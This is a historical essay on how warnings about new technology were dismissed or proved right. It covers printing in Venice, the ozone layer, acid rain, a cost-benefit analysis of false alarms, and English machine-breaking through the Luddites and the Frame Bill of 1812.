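# How warnings about transformative technology were received, dismissed and vindicated, from the machine-breakers to AI

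## What counts as a warning, a dismissal and a vindication

People have warned about new technology throughout recorded history. English weavers in the 1670s feared that new looms would take their living, and nineteenth-century engineers feared badly built steam boilers. Since the 2000s, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have said that their own field could end in human extinction. Historians, economists and regulators have studied many such episodes to ask who was right, who listened and why. Their answers depend a good deal on how they define the harm and how long after the warning they check for it, so the same episode can look like foresight or panic.

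A warning is a public claim that a technology will cause a stated harm unless someone acts. A general dislike of novelty does not count, because nobody could check it. Livelihood warnings are about machines taking jobs, lowering wages or making skills less valuable. The best-known came from the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Safety warnings are about injury, death or technology that its operators cannot control. Moral warnings are about conduct and ways of life, and Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* collects several. Socrates expected writing to weaken memory. The eighteenth-century French statesman Malesherbes worried that people were getting their news from papers instead of the pulpit. Popular journalists in the 1930s thought radio would keep children indoors and leave them feeble.

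Moral warnings are the hardest to judge afterwards. Anyone with the records can count lost jobs or burst boilers, but whether a change in manners is harmful depends on who is judging.

A dismissal is a response that sets a warning aside without acting on it. The person responding may deny that the harm will come, admit that it will but say that the gains are larger, or say that the warner is only protecting an income. Very often the people in charge say nothing.

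### Heeded and vindicated

A warning is heeded when somebody with power acts on it, whether or not it is true. It is vindicated when the harm happens with roughly the cause, scale and date that the warner gave. Writers on the subject often confuse the two. Transformer, for example, concludes that alarms over each new mass medium have mostly failed to stop it spreading. That finding is about the alarms' influence and doesn't show whether any of them was right.

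The two tests give four combinations. Governments heeded the warning about the ozone layer, and events vindicated it. Chemists said that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. A hole later opened over Antarctica, and governments agreed in the late 1980s to phase the gases out. Regulators also heeded a warning about saccharin, an artificial sweetener, but events did not vindicate it. American officials decided in 1977 to require warning labels because they believed that saccharin caused cancer in people, but later evidence cleared it, as Hansen and Tickner found in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

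Venice ignored its scribes when they complained about printing in the 1470s, and within twenty years the copying of books by hand had shrunk drastically, so events largely vindicated their warning. The remaining combination is a wrong warning that no government acted on. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and a series of large studies found no link. The study still frightened some British parents, and vaccination rates fell for a time, so a false warning can do damage even if no official acts on it.

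Hansen and Tickner count a warning as a false alarm only if a regulator acted on it and scientists have since reached at least "high confidence", which begins at 67 per cent, that the supposed risk did not exist. That standard suits a study of over-regulation, but a longer history is better served by a looser one, which counts a warning as a false alarm if the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted. Under either standard some cases are still open, and Hansen and Tickner include among these the fear that mobile phones cause brain tumours.

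### Harms that never came

The ozone case also includes an averted harm, which a generation later is easy to mistake for a false alarm. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist, told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Susan Solomon*, that the Antarctic hole came much faster and was far worse than anyone had predicted, and that at the rate things were going there would have been a hole over practically the whole planet by 2050. Governments acted, so no such hole exists. Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) describes how someone will say the ozone hole must have been nothing because nobody hears about it any more, and environmentalists will answer that nobody hears about it because they fixed it. The year 2000 computer bug, which programmers spent years repairing before the date passed quietly, led to the same argument.

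The mistake affects how people receive the next warning. When British councils withdrew their climate emergency declarations, the Green Watch team read the public comments and found people calling climate change the latest in a long line of hoaxes. In the University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"*, the team answered with the cases of acid rain and the ozone layer.

Distinguishing an averted harm from a false alarm requires evidence of what would have happened without action. It helps if part of the harm arrived before anyone acted, as the ozone hole did over Antarctica, or if some places did not act. American power stations cut their sulphur emissions and American rain has become modestly less acid, while in China and India, according to Slate Star Codex, rain was growing more acid as industry spread.

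Acid rain is harder to classify than ozone because campaigners made several claims at once. A federal research programme that spent nearly $500 million reported in 1990 that red spruce at high altitudes was suffering but most American forests were not. Its director, James Mahoney, said, "The sky is not falling, but there is a problem that needs addressing." Slate Star Codex relies on the programme's reports to judge the warning partly solved, partly alarmist and partly still current. Hansen and Tickner also rely on the programme, but they class acid rain as a real risk because some sensitive forests did suffer. They count any harm as confirmation, while the essay compares the harm with what people had claimed. It is therefore sensible to score each claim separately.

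Memory also distorts the record, because people remember the warnings that came spectacularly true and those that now sound silliest, and forget those that were half right or concerned slow losses that continue. In the late 1980s a barge of New York rubbish travelled the Atlantic coast in search of somewhere to unload, and American schoolchildren learned that the country was running out of places to put its waste. Slate Star Codex notes that people went from worrying about this idea to finding it ridiculous without anyone winning a public argument against it. Rainforest clearance continued, while Google searches for rainforests fell to about 18 per cent of their 2004 level.

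People who compile lists make the same selection on purpose. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume on early warnings contained only cases where the warning was sound and officials had failed to act. Hansen and Tickner report that its editors asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but got none they could use. Critics of regulation have published their own lists of supposed scares, and a handful of these books supplied most of the alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner later checked. Neither sort of list can show how often warnings come true, because each includes only one kind of case. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University tried to avoid this problem by using 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had selected. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he chose old cases because time and better knowledge had made it possible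 to judge many of them.

### Five questions, and a monk in Venice

Five questions help clarify each case. Who warned, and what did they stand to lose? What harm did they foresee, from what cause, and by when? Who replied, and with what argument? Who acted? What happened? The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* put similar questions to its contributors, starting with the date of the first credible scientific warning and going on to what the responsible bodies did or failed to do. This history goes back to weavers and monks, so it cannot require warnings to be scientific. It also has to ask about money, because a warner's income is easy to attack.

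Filippo de Strata is a good first case because he gave both a moral warning and a warning about livelihoods in a few pages. He was a monk at San Cipriano on Murano, an island in the Venetian lagoon. The historian Alexander Lee, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, calls him a Dominican, while other accounts say he was a Benedictine. Some time between August 1473 and December 1474, he addressed a Latin polemic to Nicolò Marcello, the Doge, Venice's chief magistrate. Printing had reached the city only in 1469.

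De Strata's address to the Doge, reproduced in English in History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing*, shows what he stood to lose. He copied and translated books by hand. He enclosed one, a set of saints' lives he had abridged himself, and hoped for "a gift" or "a reward". He told the Doge that writing "brings in gold for us" and that the printers' competition had driven him from his home.

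The harms de Strata described all came from the low price of printed books. He complained that printers sold so cheaply that "a true writer", meaning a scribe, "dies of hunger". Because anyone could now afford books, boys and girls were learning vice from the love poetry of Tibullus and Ovid, and ignorant men were buying a few volumes and setting up as teachers. Writing, he said, "is a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print." Lee adds two complaints from de Strata's polemics, which include a second attack in verse some twenty years later: hurried printers put out texts full of errors, and Italian Bibles would tempt the unlearned to interpret scripture for themselves. De Strata thought the damage had already begun, and he asked the Doge "to lay low the printing-presses".

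Nobody in the sources answers him directly, and History of Information records that Venice virtually ignored him. But people were already making the case for printing before he wrote. Bishop Giovanni Andrea de Bussi had called it a "holy art" in 1468 and thought that even the poorest man could now build a library. The humanist Benedetto Brugnoli later reckoned that twenty men could print more in a month than a hundred had copied in a year. On the moral question, the Franciscan friar Bernardino da Feltre held that God had shed so much light through print that there was no longer any excuse for sin. None of these men had anything to offer the scribes. Modern readers have dismissed his warning by questioning his motive. History of Information suggests that the scribes' lost income, more than any worry about corruption, lay behind the protest. That may well be so, but it does not count against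 what he said about prices, which a working scribe was in a good position to know.

People with less at stake shared his doubts about quality. The humanist Niccolò Perotti wrote in 1470 that the books then in print were so inaccurate that it would have been better never to have printed them.

For a long time, hardly anyone in Venice acted on warnings about printing. The government had already taken the other side. In 1469 it gave a German printer, Johannes of Speyer, a five-year monopoly and promised the new art "all our goodwill and resources" (Kostylo 2008, *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*). He died within months, the monopoly lapsed, and the state left printing almost uncontrolled until 1515. Scribes in Genoa asked for less. On 12 May 1472 they and the illuminators petitioned their city council to stop German printers from producing breviaries, missals, books of hours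 and grammars. They warned about their livelihoods, made no moral argument, and named the goods at issue. History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers* reports that Bartolomeo Lupoto, a bookseller who had dealt only in manuscripts, then began selling printed books with hand decoration.

Surviving manuscripts dated by their scribes give a rough measure of the decline in hand-copying. The historian Paul Needham counted 1,035 from 1466 to 1470, 800 from 1471 to 1475, 531 from 1476 to 1480, and only 309 from 1486 to 1490, according to History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*. About 325 to 350 printed editions survive from before 1470, and nearly 800 from 1472 and 1473 alone. Needham and White's *Epilogue* puts the number surviving from 1470 to 1500 at about 28,000. Kostylo's figures also support the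 complaint about price, since a printed book cost a quarter to a fifth as much to produce as a handwritten copy.

De Strata was therefore right about the direction, the cause and the date, but he overstated the scale. Needham's count is a sample of books and can't show for certain what happened to scribes' incomes, and Lee finds customers still commissioning manuscripts decades later. Many printers struggled too. Of the hundred or so printing houses at work in Venice up to 1490, ten lasted to the end of the century. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges turned to printing, then went back to copying when his press failed.

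Two of the other warnings came true. Printers flooded the market with bad texts. A wildly inaccurate Ovid came out in Bologna in 1471 and, because it was first, pushed aside a much better one printed in Rome a few months later. Print also helped spread religious dissent during the Reformation. The warning about morals can't be called right or wrong. Young women in Venice could certainly read Ovid, as de Strata predicted, but few people today would call that a harm.

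### The cost of two errors

People can err by ignoring a true warning or by acting on a false one, and the two errors seldom do equal harm. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and reliably prevents a harm that would cost 50. Doing nothing costs, on average, 50 times the chance of the harm, while acting always costs 1, so acting is cheaper on average once the chance passes 2 per cent.

Suppose a hundred warnings each have a 4 per cent chance of being true. Acting on them all costs 100. Ignoring them all costs about 200, because on average four come true at 50 apiece. Acting is therefore the better policy, even though about 96 of the warnings will be false alarms. A list of those false alarms would not show whether to ignore the next warning. That depends on whether the proportion of warnings that come true is above 2 per cent, the point at which acting and ignoring cost the same.

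Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same calculation to Aesop's fable. Answering a shout costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, or $60. A wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. Up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

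The boy still has to allow for the villagers' impatience, though. Roulston and Smith, writing about weather forecasts, also tried a model in which people respond less often the more freely the forecaster warns. In its simplest version, which assumes that high probabilities come up as often as low ones, the best threshold for warning rises to a probability of about 58 per cent, even when precautions cost almost nothing. With rare events and a very impatient public, holding back saves less than 5 per cent of the expected cost, and they concede that the real link between false alarms and public response is poorly understood.

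The sum also fails to justify acting on unlikely harms when precautions are expensive. If a precaution costs 25 and the harm would cost 50, the chance of harm has to exceed one half before acting is worthwhile. A label on saccharin was cheap. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers in New Jersey, President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole American population at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner attribute some deaths to the programme. Closing the presses, as de Strata wanted, would have been more expensive still, because Venice would have lost the largest book trade in Europe to save the scribes' trade.

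The rule also fails if everyone who warns claims a vast harm. If the claimed harm rises from 50 to a million, the threshold drops to one chance in a million, which no one can estimate and almost any story will pass. A government that followed the rule would have to act on every alarm it heard, and the small costs would add up to more than it could bear. Sometimes it would also face boundless harms whether it acted or not. De Strata considered the corruption of the young a boundless harm. Bernardino da Feltre believed that God was working through print, so he would have considered a ban a boundless harm too.

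## 1675 to 1809: weavers and spinners against new machines

Two centuries after the scribes of Venice and Genoa complained about printing, English textile workers made much the same complaint about looms. In 1675 the silk weavers of Spitalfields, a poor district of London with many migrants, rioted for four days. They broke and burned new looms on which, by one account, one man could do the work of nearly twenty. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* (2025), counts this as the first major recorded act of machine-breaking. Nobody wrote down what the weavers had said beforehand or how long the looms had been running. Newspapers and officials reported attacks far more often than threats or grumbling, so the surviving record is weighted towards warnings that ended in violence. The weavers also protested peacefully, marching on Parliament with their employers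 in 1689 and 1697 to ask for protection for the trade.

Machine-breaking is poor evidence that workers opposed machinery. In the early 1710s London stocking-makers smashed knitting frames because their masters were breaking the rules on apprentices. Frames of that kind had been in use for a century. Striking miners near Newcastle wrecked pumping engines in 1789 to make sure all work stopped. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot".

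The Nottingham stocking trade shows the usual order of events. Framework knitters there formed an association in 1776–7 to oppose the influx of untrained labour, and it grew strong enough to help elect a friendly member of Parliament in October 1778. They petitioned, and a bill to regulate wages and apprenticeship went before Parliament but failed. The knitters then sacked the houses of Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them, and destroyed some 300 of his frames before soldiers stopped them. Again the frames were an old technology, and the knitters' grievance was about who worked them and for how much.

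### Jennies and water frames

A woman at a spinning wheel spun one thread at a time, and a parliamentary committee heard in 1736 that it took four spinners to keep one weaver supplied. In the 1760s James Hargreaves of Lancashire built the spinning jenny, a hand-turned frame on which one person could spin many threads at once. It had eight spindles in 1767 and sixteen or more in 1770, and by 1784 some jennies had eighty, according to George Daniels in *The early English cotton industry* (1920).

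Crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned spinning jennies and pulled down the houses of weavers who kept them. Griffin dates this to late 1768 and early 1769, Daniels to 1767. The resistance soon faded because the cotton trade was growing fast enough to employ the people the jennies had displaced.

The larger machines met more bitter resistance. Richard Arkwright's water-powered frames drew out cotton between rollers to make thread strong enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads of a cloth. In 1779 a crowd attacked his mill at Birkacre, near Chorley. The defenders shot two men dead and a third drowned, but the crowd came back and destroyed the mill. They meant to go on through Bolton, Manchester and Stockport to Arkwright's factory at Cromford in Derbyshire. Manchester's magistrates and merchants resolved to arm a force against them, but the rising ended at Bolton. Petitions usually came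 before riots, but in Wigan the riot led the magistrates, manufacturers and inhabitants to negotiate. They suspended the machines that ran on water and horse power and promised to lay the workers' grievances before Parliament.

### The argument of 1780

The cotton spinners' petition reached the Commons in April 1780. The spinners blamed much of the distress on the American war, which had closed markets in Spain, the Mediterranean and elsewhere. They also said the patent machines threatened them with total loss of employment, made inferior goods and enriched only their owners. Manchester manufacturers sent a counter-petition arguing that if Parliament acted against the machines, foreigners would use them instead.

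A committee heard both sides two months later. The petitioners' witnesses said that one patent machine did the work of nine people with hand tools, and that a woman with a single spindle now earned 3 to 5 pence a day, down from 10 to 15 sixteen years before. The manufacturers' witnesses admitted the fall and put current earnings at 3 or 4 pence. The two sides disagreed about current earnings on a jenny of 24 spindles, which the petitioners put at 4 to 6 shillings a week and the manufacturers at 2 shillings or more a day, or at least 12 shillings over a six-day week. The manufacturers also said that the trade had doubled in ten years, that looms had trebled and that weavers' wages had risen. The committee based its resolutions on this evidence, and the House passed them without opposition.

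The petitioners approved of the small jenny, which poor families could own, and cited it as proof that nobody needed Arkwright's machines. Daniels thinks other people in the trade who resented Arkwright's patent were behind part of the petition.

Ralph Mather and a co-author who signed himself W. C. argued the spinners' side in a fifteen-page pamphlet of about 1780, *An impartial representation of the case of the poor cotton spinners in Lancashire*, which included "a mode proposed to the legislature for their relief". This is probably the booklet that the economic historian Benjamin Schneider describes without naming in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. The booklet he describes called for a tax on spinning machines because they were replacing workers, and he thinks it may be the first proposal of an automation tax. The tax would have left the machines running, so it was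 a milder demand than the rioters'.

Defenders of the machines published replies in the same year. *Letters on the utility and policy of employing machines to shorten labour*, published in London, was a forty-page response to the Lancashire disturbances. Library cataloguers list it under Thomas Bentley. Dorning Rasbotham, a magistrate who lived near Bolton, addressed the workers themselves in *Thoughts on the use of machines, in the cotton manufacture* (1780), calling himself "a friend of the poor".

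James Ogden, in *A Description of Manchester* (1783), summarises a printed address by Rasbotham, presumably the same one, although he places it before the attacks on the water-powered machines. Rasbotham told the weavers that jennies were in their own interest. He said that spinners had been insolent to them while yarn was scarce, and that families with jennies were already better off and had work for their children. He also reminded the weavers of the flying shuttle, which let one weaver work faster and make wider cloth. There had been a similar clamour against it and its inventor had gone to France, he said, but now weavers everywhere used it and profited. Ogden says the address produced "a general acquiescence" in jennies up to a certain size, which owners soon exceeded three or four times over.

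It was sound advice for weavers, who needed the yarn. But Rasbotham was using one false alarm to discredit another warning. The shuttle was a poor guide to what would happen to spinners, because it had sped up the work of the weavers who feared it, while the jenny did the spinner's work for her.

Owners sometimes offered a public test to settle whether a machine would put people out of work. In March 1773, over a thousand people gathered in Leicester to protest against a new stocking-frame, and one of its proprietors denied that it would cost any jobs (Wykes 1978). He proposed a demonstration and promised to hand over the frame for destruction if it proved harmful to them, but the crowd intervened just before it was ready to run. A demonstration could have shown how fast the frame knitted, but hardly how many knitters the town would employ ten years later.

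Daniels thought the Commons had acted in the only reasonable way in 1780, since war and high food prices explained most of the distress. He is right about the timing, and Griffin also finds that the great waves of machine-breaking came in slumps. Bad times may explain why people rioted in a particular year, but they explain less well why women's pay at the spinning wheel had fallen by more than half while the trade, on the manufacturers' own evidence, had doubled.

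### The woollen trades and the repeal of 1809

Wool workers in the West Country, a cloth-making region of south-west England, held machines off for longer. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies from spreading there until the late 1780s. Griffin explains the regional difference by who stood to lose. Scribbling engines, which combed out fleece ready for spinning, met some opposition in Yorkshire in the mid-1780s, but Yorkshire workshops soon adopted them because journeymen did the scribbling as one job among several. In the West Country, scribbling was a specialist trade, and wealthy clothiers (merchants who organised cloth-making) employed the scribblers directly. When Joseph Phelps of Bradford-upon-Avon tried to bring in an engine in 1791, the scribblers resisted fiercely.

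Wool workers also expected the authorities to protect them, and had some reason to. During the West Country weavers' disputes of 1726–7, government commissioners had condemned the clothiers and backed the weavers. By the end of the century that protection was disappearing. William Cunningham reports in *The Industrial Revolution* that nearly fifty thousand men combed wool by hand when combing machines arrived in the 1790s. More than forty petitions supported a bill to suppress the machine, but the Commons rejected the bill.

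The most serious conflict before the Luddites came in Wiltshire in 1802. Shearmen finished cloth by raising its surface fibres and cutting them level. The gig mill mechanised the raising and the shearing frame the cutting. Workers had destroyed a gig mill near Frome in 1767, and opponents had unsuccessfully prosecuted the owner of another in 1795. When two Warminster clothiers introduced gig mills in April 1802, their workers walked out and the strike spread. Attackers cut down a clothier's trees and set fire to clothiers' farm property, and farm labourers refused to help put out the fires. John Jones, who had a new six-storey factory at Staverton, asked for troops and then, provocatively, installed shearing frames as well. Attackers broke his windows, but armed guards prevented further damage.

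The workers also argued in court that the mills were a "nuisance", but the grand jury consisted of frightened property owners and the attempt failed. The violence raised wages for a time in some places, stopped many mills, and kept most clothiers from using the new machines for several more years.

The workers' remaining legal recourse was a statute from the reign of Philip and Mary in the 1550s, which barred employers throughout the woollen trades from hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. The Gloucestershire Cloth Weavers' Society, which had 3,000 members, wanted Parliament to apply the rule to workshops where clothiers gathered looms under one roof. Parliament instead repealed it in 1809. A select committee had examined weavers' grievances the year before without result, and a petition with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures also failed. When weavers held mass meetings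 in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead. A strike then won a 20 per cent pay rise, which employers withdrew when trade slackened in late 1810. The first Luddite attacks came a few months later.

### The spinners nobody counted

Shearmen and framework knitters were skilled men with trade clubs and funds, and machine-breaking was almost entirely a male practice. The largest group to lose work to the machines was women who spun at home. In a 2026 article in *Past & Present*, Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, 8 per cent of the population, were spinning by hand around 1770, which probably made it the largest employment outside farming. That was "nearly one in six women and children", as he puts it in a passage quoted in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* His estimate is cautious, since the historian Craig Muldrew had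 suggested perhaps 10 per cent for England, and Schneider himself had gone up to 20 per cent of women and children in a 2023 working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*.

Britain had no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider gathered more than 200 descriptive sources and recorded any information on whether women had work, what kind it was, and why work had disappeared. The study relies mainly on three large surveys.

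The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and collected reports from correspondents. Women could find work almost everywhere he covered, and more than half of the places reported spinning. In 1797 Frederick Eden published three volumes on the condition of the poor, which covered fewer places. Only a handful of them had little or seasonal work for women. The third survey came from the royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, which sent questions to parishes and published the answers in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 per cent, including some of the same parishes, reported seasonal work, and 14 per cent reported none. Some parishes blamed the loss of spinning, though they had not been asked about it.

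Schneider also compared the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies, so that a change in which parishes answered could not explain the result. Around 1770 only one of these places had little or irregular work, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and over 20 per cent reported that women's work was seasonal.

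Eden's survey came seventeen years after the spinners had warned of ruin in their petition. A careful observer could still find women at work in most places, and might reasonably have concluded that the warning was false. Machines took over cotton first, and wool and flax later. Schneider dates the first effects to the 1780s and finds that they lasted until at least the mid-1830s. Some contemporaries did see what was coming. In a text of 1794 that Fordham University has put online, a writer reckoned that with the new machines "20 Girls do the work of 2,000 Women and Children". Schneider's estimate is of the same order, with output per worker rising more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

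Several things kept the loss of spinning work out of the history books. Women fitted spinning around harvest work and other jobs, and few had a formal occupation that a clerk might have recorded. When the spinning disappeared, many still had some work in summer, so the loss showed up more as idle winters than as outright unemployment. Cunningham described thousands of southern families in great want as spinning pay fell, but he thought contemporaries had probably assumed the trouble was temporary. In the 1790s the Berkshire magistrates, meeting at Speenhamland, decided that the poor needed more help, and Cunningham believed such relief had hidden the change. Later economic historians wanted figures, and nobody had compiled any from the descriptions.

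### Objections to the finding

The parish reports and the wage evidence of 1780 both count against the view of some scholars that women left paid work by choice because they preferred housework or leisure, though no doubt some did. The parishes reported whether work was available, and in the matched places it had disappeared. In 1780 both sides agreed that a day at a single spindle now paid only a few pence. A woman who gave up spinning at that wage made a choice of a sort, but she made it after cheap machine-made yarn had taken away most of what spinning paid.

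The objection that descriptions cannot yield a rate of unemployment is harder to answer, and Schneider concedes it. His figures for 1834 are percentages of parishes, so a hamlet counts as much as a town. The three categories overlap, so they cannot be added together. The replies also do not isolate the effect of spinning machines, because they came only a few years after the depression of 1830, when farm labourers of both sexes were short of work. The unprompted remarks about spinning are the best evidence that the machines were a large part of the cause, though they do not show how large.

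Economists also disagree about what counts as technological unemployment. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, found that some apply the term to any occupation that loses its work and others only to a rise in the national unemployment rate. Nobody can apply the second definition to this period, because there was no national rate. On that definition, the period can't rule out the economic historian Joel Mokyr's doubts that technology has ever caused mass, lasting unemployment.

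The claim that other work grew was true for weavers, as the manufacturers had told the Commons. But in 1851 the new textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the British population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Work equal to about 7.5 per cent of the population therefore had to come from somewhere else. That figure compares two dates eighty years apart, so it measures the shortfall in jobs, not the number of women dismissed. Schneider accepts that some spinners surely found other jobs, but writes that many could find only "seasonal and insecure employment in agriculture".

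Bootmaking went differently in the later nineteenth century. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) gives the abstract of a study based on more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. As bootmaking mechanised, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, because the old trade shrank mainly as young men stopped entering it. Schneider calls spinning atypical because it employed so many people and the machines outproduced them so completely. A spinner in 1780 also had less time to adjust than a bootmaker's son choosing a trade, because her pay had collapsed while she was still spinning.

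## 1811 to 1816: the Luddites and the answer they got

The Luddites broke machines in the English Midlands and the north, mostly between March 1811 and April 1812. They signed their threatening letters as Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice who was told to "square his needles", meaning to adjust his knitting frame, and flattened its workings with a hammer. Smith, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, thinks Ludd was probably real, while the historians in NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) think he probably never lived. Newspapers spread the name, and by May 1812 a fifteen-year-old mill hand in Gloucestershire was threatening his employer under the name "E. Lud".

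Trade was bad everywhere. Britain was blockading Napoleon's Europe, the United States had closed its ports to British ships in 1809, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor. But the workers who used Ludd's name were in different trades and feared different machines.

### Three trades, three machines

In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire the trade was stockings. Most knitters worked at home on frames rented by the week, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, explains that knitters traditionally made a "full-wrought" stocking as a tube, but on a wide frame they could make a flat sheet, from which other workers cut stockings and sewed them up the back. These "cut-ups" needed much less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and half-trained apprentices. The wide frame was old, and knitters had long used it for pantaloons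 without dispute. Besides cut-ups, they complained about falling piece rates, people outside the trade who bought frames just to rent them out, and hosiers who paid in goods instead of cash.

The shearing frame also threatened Yorkshire's croppers, who did the same work as the Wiltshire shearmen. Their hope of legal protection had ended in 1809, when Parliament repealed the old woollen statutes. Some small employers disliked the machine too, and bought it only because they could not otherwise match the prices of the big mills. James Brook of Honley, who had just bought a shearing frame, took it apart for fear of an attack. The Luddites smashed it anyway and left all his other shears undamaged.

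In Lancashire and Cheshire the Luddites' target was the power loom. Inventors had been working on it since the 1780s, and by 1811 a steam-driven version could weave coarse calico at a profit. Cotton weavers, who worked at home, saw that the loom would end their way of working and tried without success to persuade manufacturers to limit its use. Machine-breaking in these counties became mixed up with food riots and demands for political reform. In Stockport two men in women's clothes led crowds through the district as "General Ludd's wives".

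### Arnold, from hostages to hammers

In February and early March 1811 knitters broke into workshops in Arnold, a knitting village four miles from Nottingham, and took out the jack-wires, without which a frame could not work. They broke nothing, and according to Griffin they held the wires in local churches and would return them if the hosiers paid fair prices in cash, employed men who had served apprenticeships and stopped making cut-ups.

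The hosiers refused. On 11 March a large crowd of village knitters gathered in Nottingham market place to complain to them. The magistrates called out troops, and the crowd left quietly. Later that day many of the same people met at Arnold and broke about 60 frames, or 50 by Randall's account. Small disguised parties broke more over the next fortnight. On 26 March the Nottingham hosiers held a public meeting, condemned the attacks, and recommended that the whole trade go back to the old prices for full-fashioned work, which meant a pay rise for the knitters. The knitters had gained nothing earlier by taking hostages.

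The truce lasted through the summer. In the autumn trade worsened and hosiers used more wide frames. On the night of 10 November a crowd attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell, after a letter from "Ned Lu[d]" had apparently warned him. The defenders shot one of the attackers dead. The rest forced their way in and destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, but spared the standard ones. Within weeks some bands were also breaking standard frames if the owner paid below the agreed price or employed women on them. Groups of hosiers made new offers in November and December, but no one could force the hosiers who ignored them to comply, and the attacks began again.

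Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, counts 151 incidents in the region up to February 1812, 124 of them in Nottinghamshire. William Felkin, the trade's nineteenth-century historian, put the number of broken frames at over a thousand.

### Bad stockings

The knitters also argued that cut-ups cheated the buyer, and they thought the law supported them. They read their company's 1663 charter from Charles II as allowing only full-wrought stockings and permitting the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". The *Nottingham Review* explained in December 1811 that people were breaking the frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worth little and "deceptive to the eye". A poster accused the hosier Charles Lacy of making £15,000 from fraudulent cotton net while reducing seven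 hundred workers to poverty.

This argument linked the interests of the trade to those of its customers, which gave people who didn't care what a knitter earned a reason to listen. Knitters were as well placed to judge a stocking as a Venetian scribe was to judge the price of books. But their remedy would also have put their own prices back up, so an opponent could treat the concern for buyers as a cover. A hosier might also have said that some customers preferred a cheap stocking to none.

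The knitters took their argument to Parliament in the spring of 1812. Their leader, Gravener Henson, organised a petition for a law "preventing frauds and abuses" in the trade, and more than 10,000 people signed it within days. He thought only "Dr Smith's Disciples", followers of the economist Adam Smith, stood in the way, but their opposition was enough to defeat the bill. The Commons cut it down and the Lords rejected it in July. Lord Sidmouth, the Home Secretary, hoped that "no such principle would be again attempted" in any bill sent to the House. The Lords objected to regulating trade at all, so they never had to decide whether the stockings were bad.

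### Rewards, troops and the gallows

Local authorities first tried to buy information through a secret committee of Nottingham officials and hosiers, which offered £2,000. A declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" then offered £2,000 for the names of people spreading false rumours about the frame-breakers. The town clerk, George Coldham, admitted it was hard to find a knitter who was not "heart and soul" in the cause.

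The government sent soldiers. Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, said that the 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry sent to Nottingham were a larger force than any earlier local disturbance had required. By May 1812 General Maitland had about 7,000 men around Manchester, and one historian estimates that, counting the militia, perhaps 35,000 soldiers were available across the three regions.

Ryder also asked Parliament for the death penalty. An Act of 1788 already allowed courts to transport frame-breakers overseas for fourteen years, but nobody had ever used it successfully. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports the Lords' debate on the new bill on 27 February 1812. Lord Liverpool, for the government, said that the terror of death would work where lesser punishments had failed, and that the law would be temporary. The Lord Chancellor blamed the riots on a "mistaken notion" among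 the workers that machinery harmed them, and said that all the improvements were to their advantage. The Earl of Lauderdale opposed the bill but agreed with him about machines. He said it was certain that better machinery improved the condition of the people employed in a trade, because demand for labour rose "in a very short time". The government and one of its leading critics dismissed the warning on the same ground, and neither offered any evidence about stockings, cloth or calico.

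The poet Lord Byron, whose family home was in Nottinghamshire, used his first speech in the House to oppose the bill. Two days earlier he had written to his ally Lord Holland that he feared seeming "half a frame-breaker myself". King's Collections quotes the letter in the introduction to its display on his time in Parliament. In the debate he said that one man on the new frames did the work of many, and that they produced poor goods for export, which the trade called "spider work". He spoke ironically of workmen who "in the foolishness of their hearts" thought the welfare of the poor mattered more than the enrichment of a few. But he defended the men's desperation more firmly than their view of the machine. He allowed that when trade was good the frames might have helped the masters without hurting the men, and he blamed the distress mainly on eighteen years of war.

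Byron objected on practical grounds that witnesses who had kept silent when the penalty was transportation were unlikely to speak when it was death. Holland said the bill was a response to the difficulty of catching offenders and would make them harder to catch. The opposition lost a vote to adjourn by 17 to 32. On 2 March, four days after the debate, Byron anonymously published a newspaper satire, *Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill*, which proposed hanging weavers "in clusters round each Manufactory". The bill became law that month.

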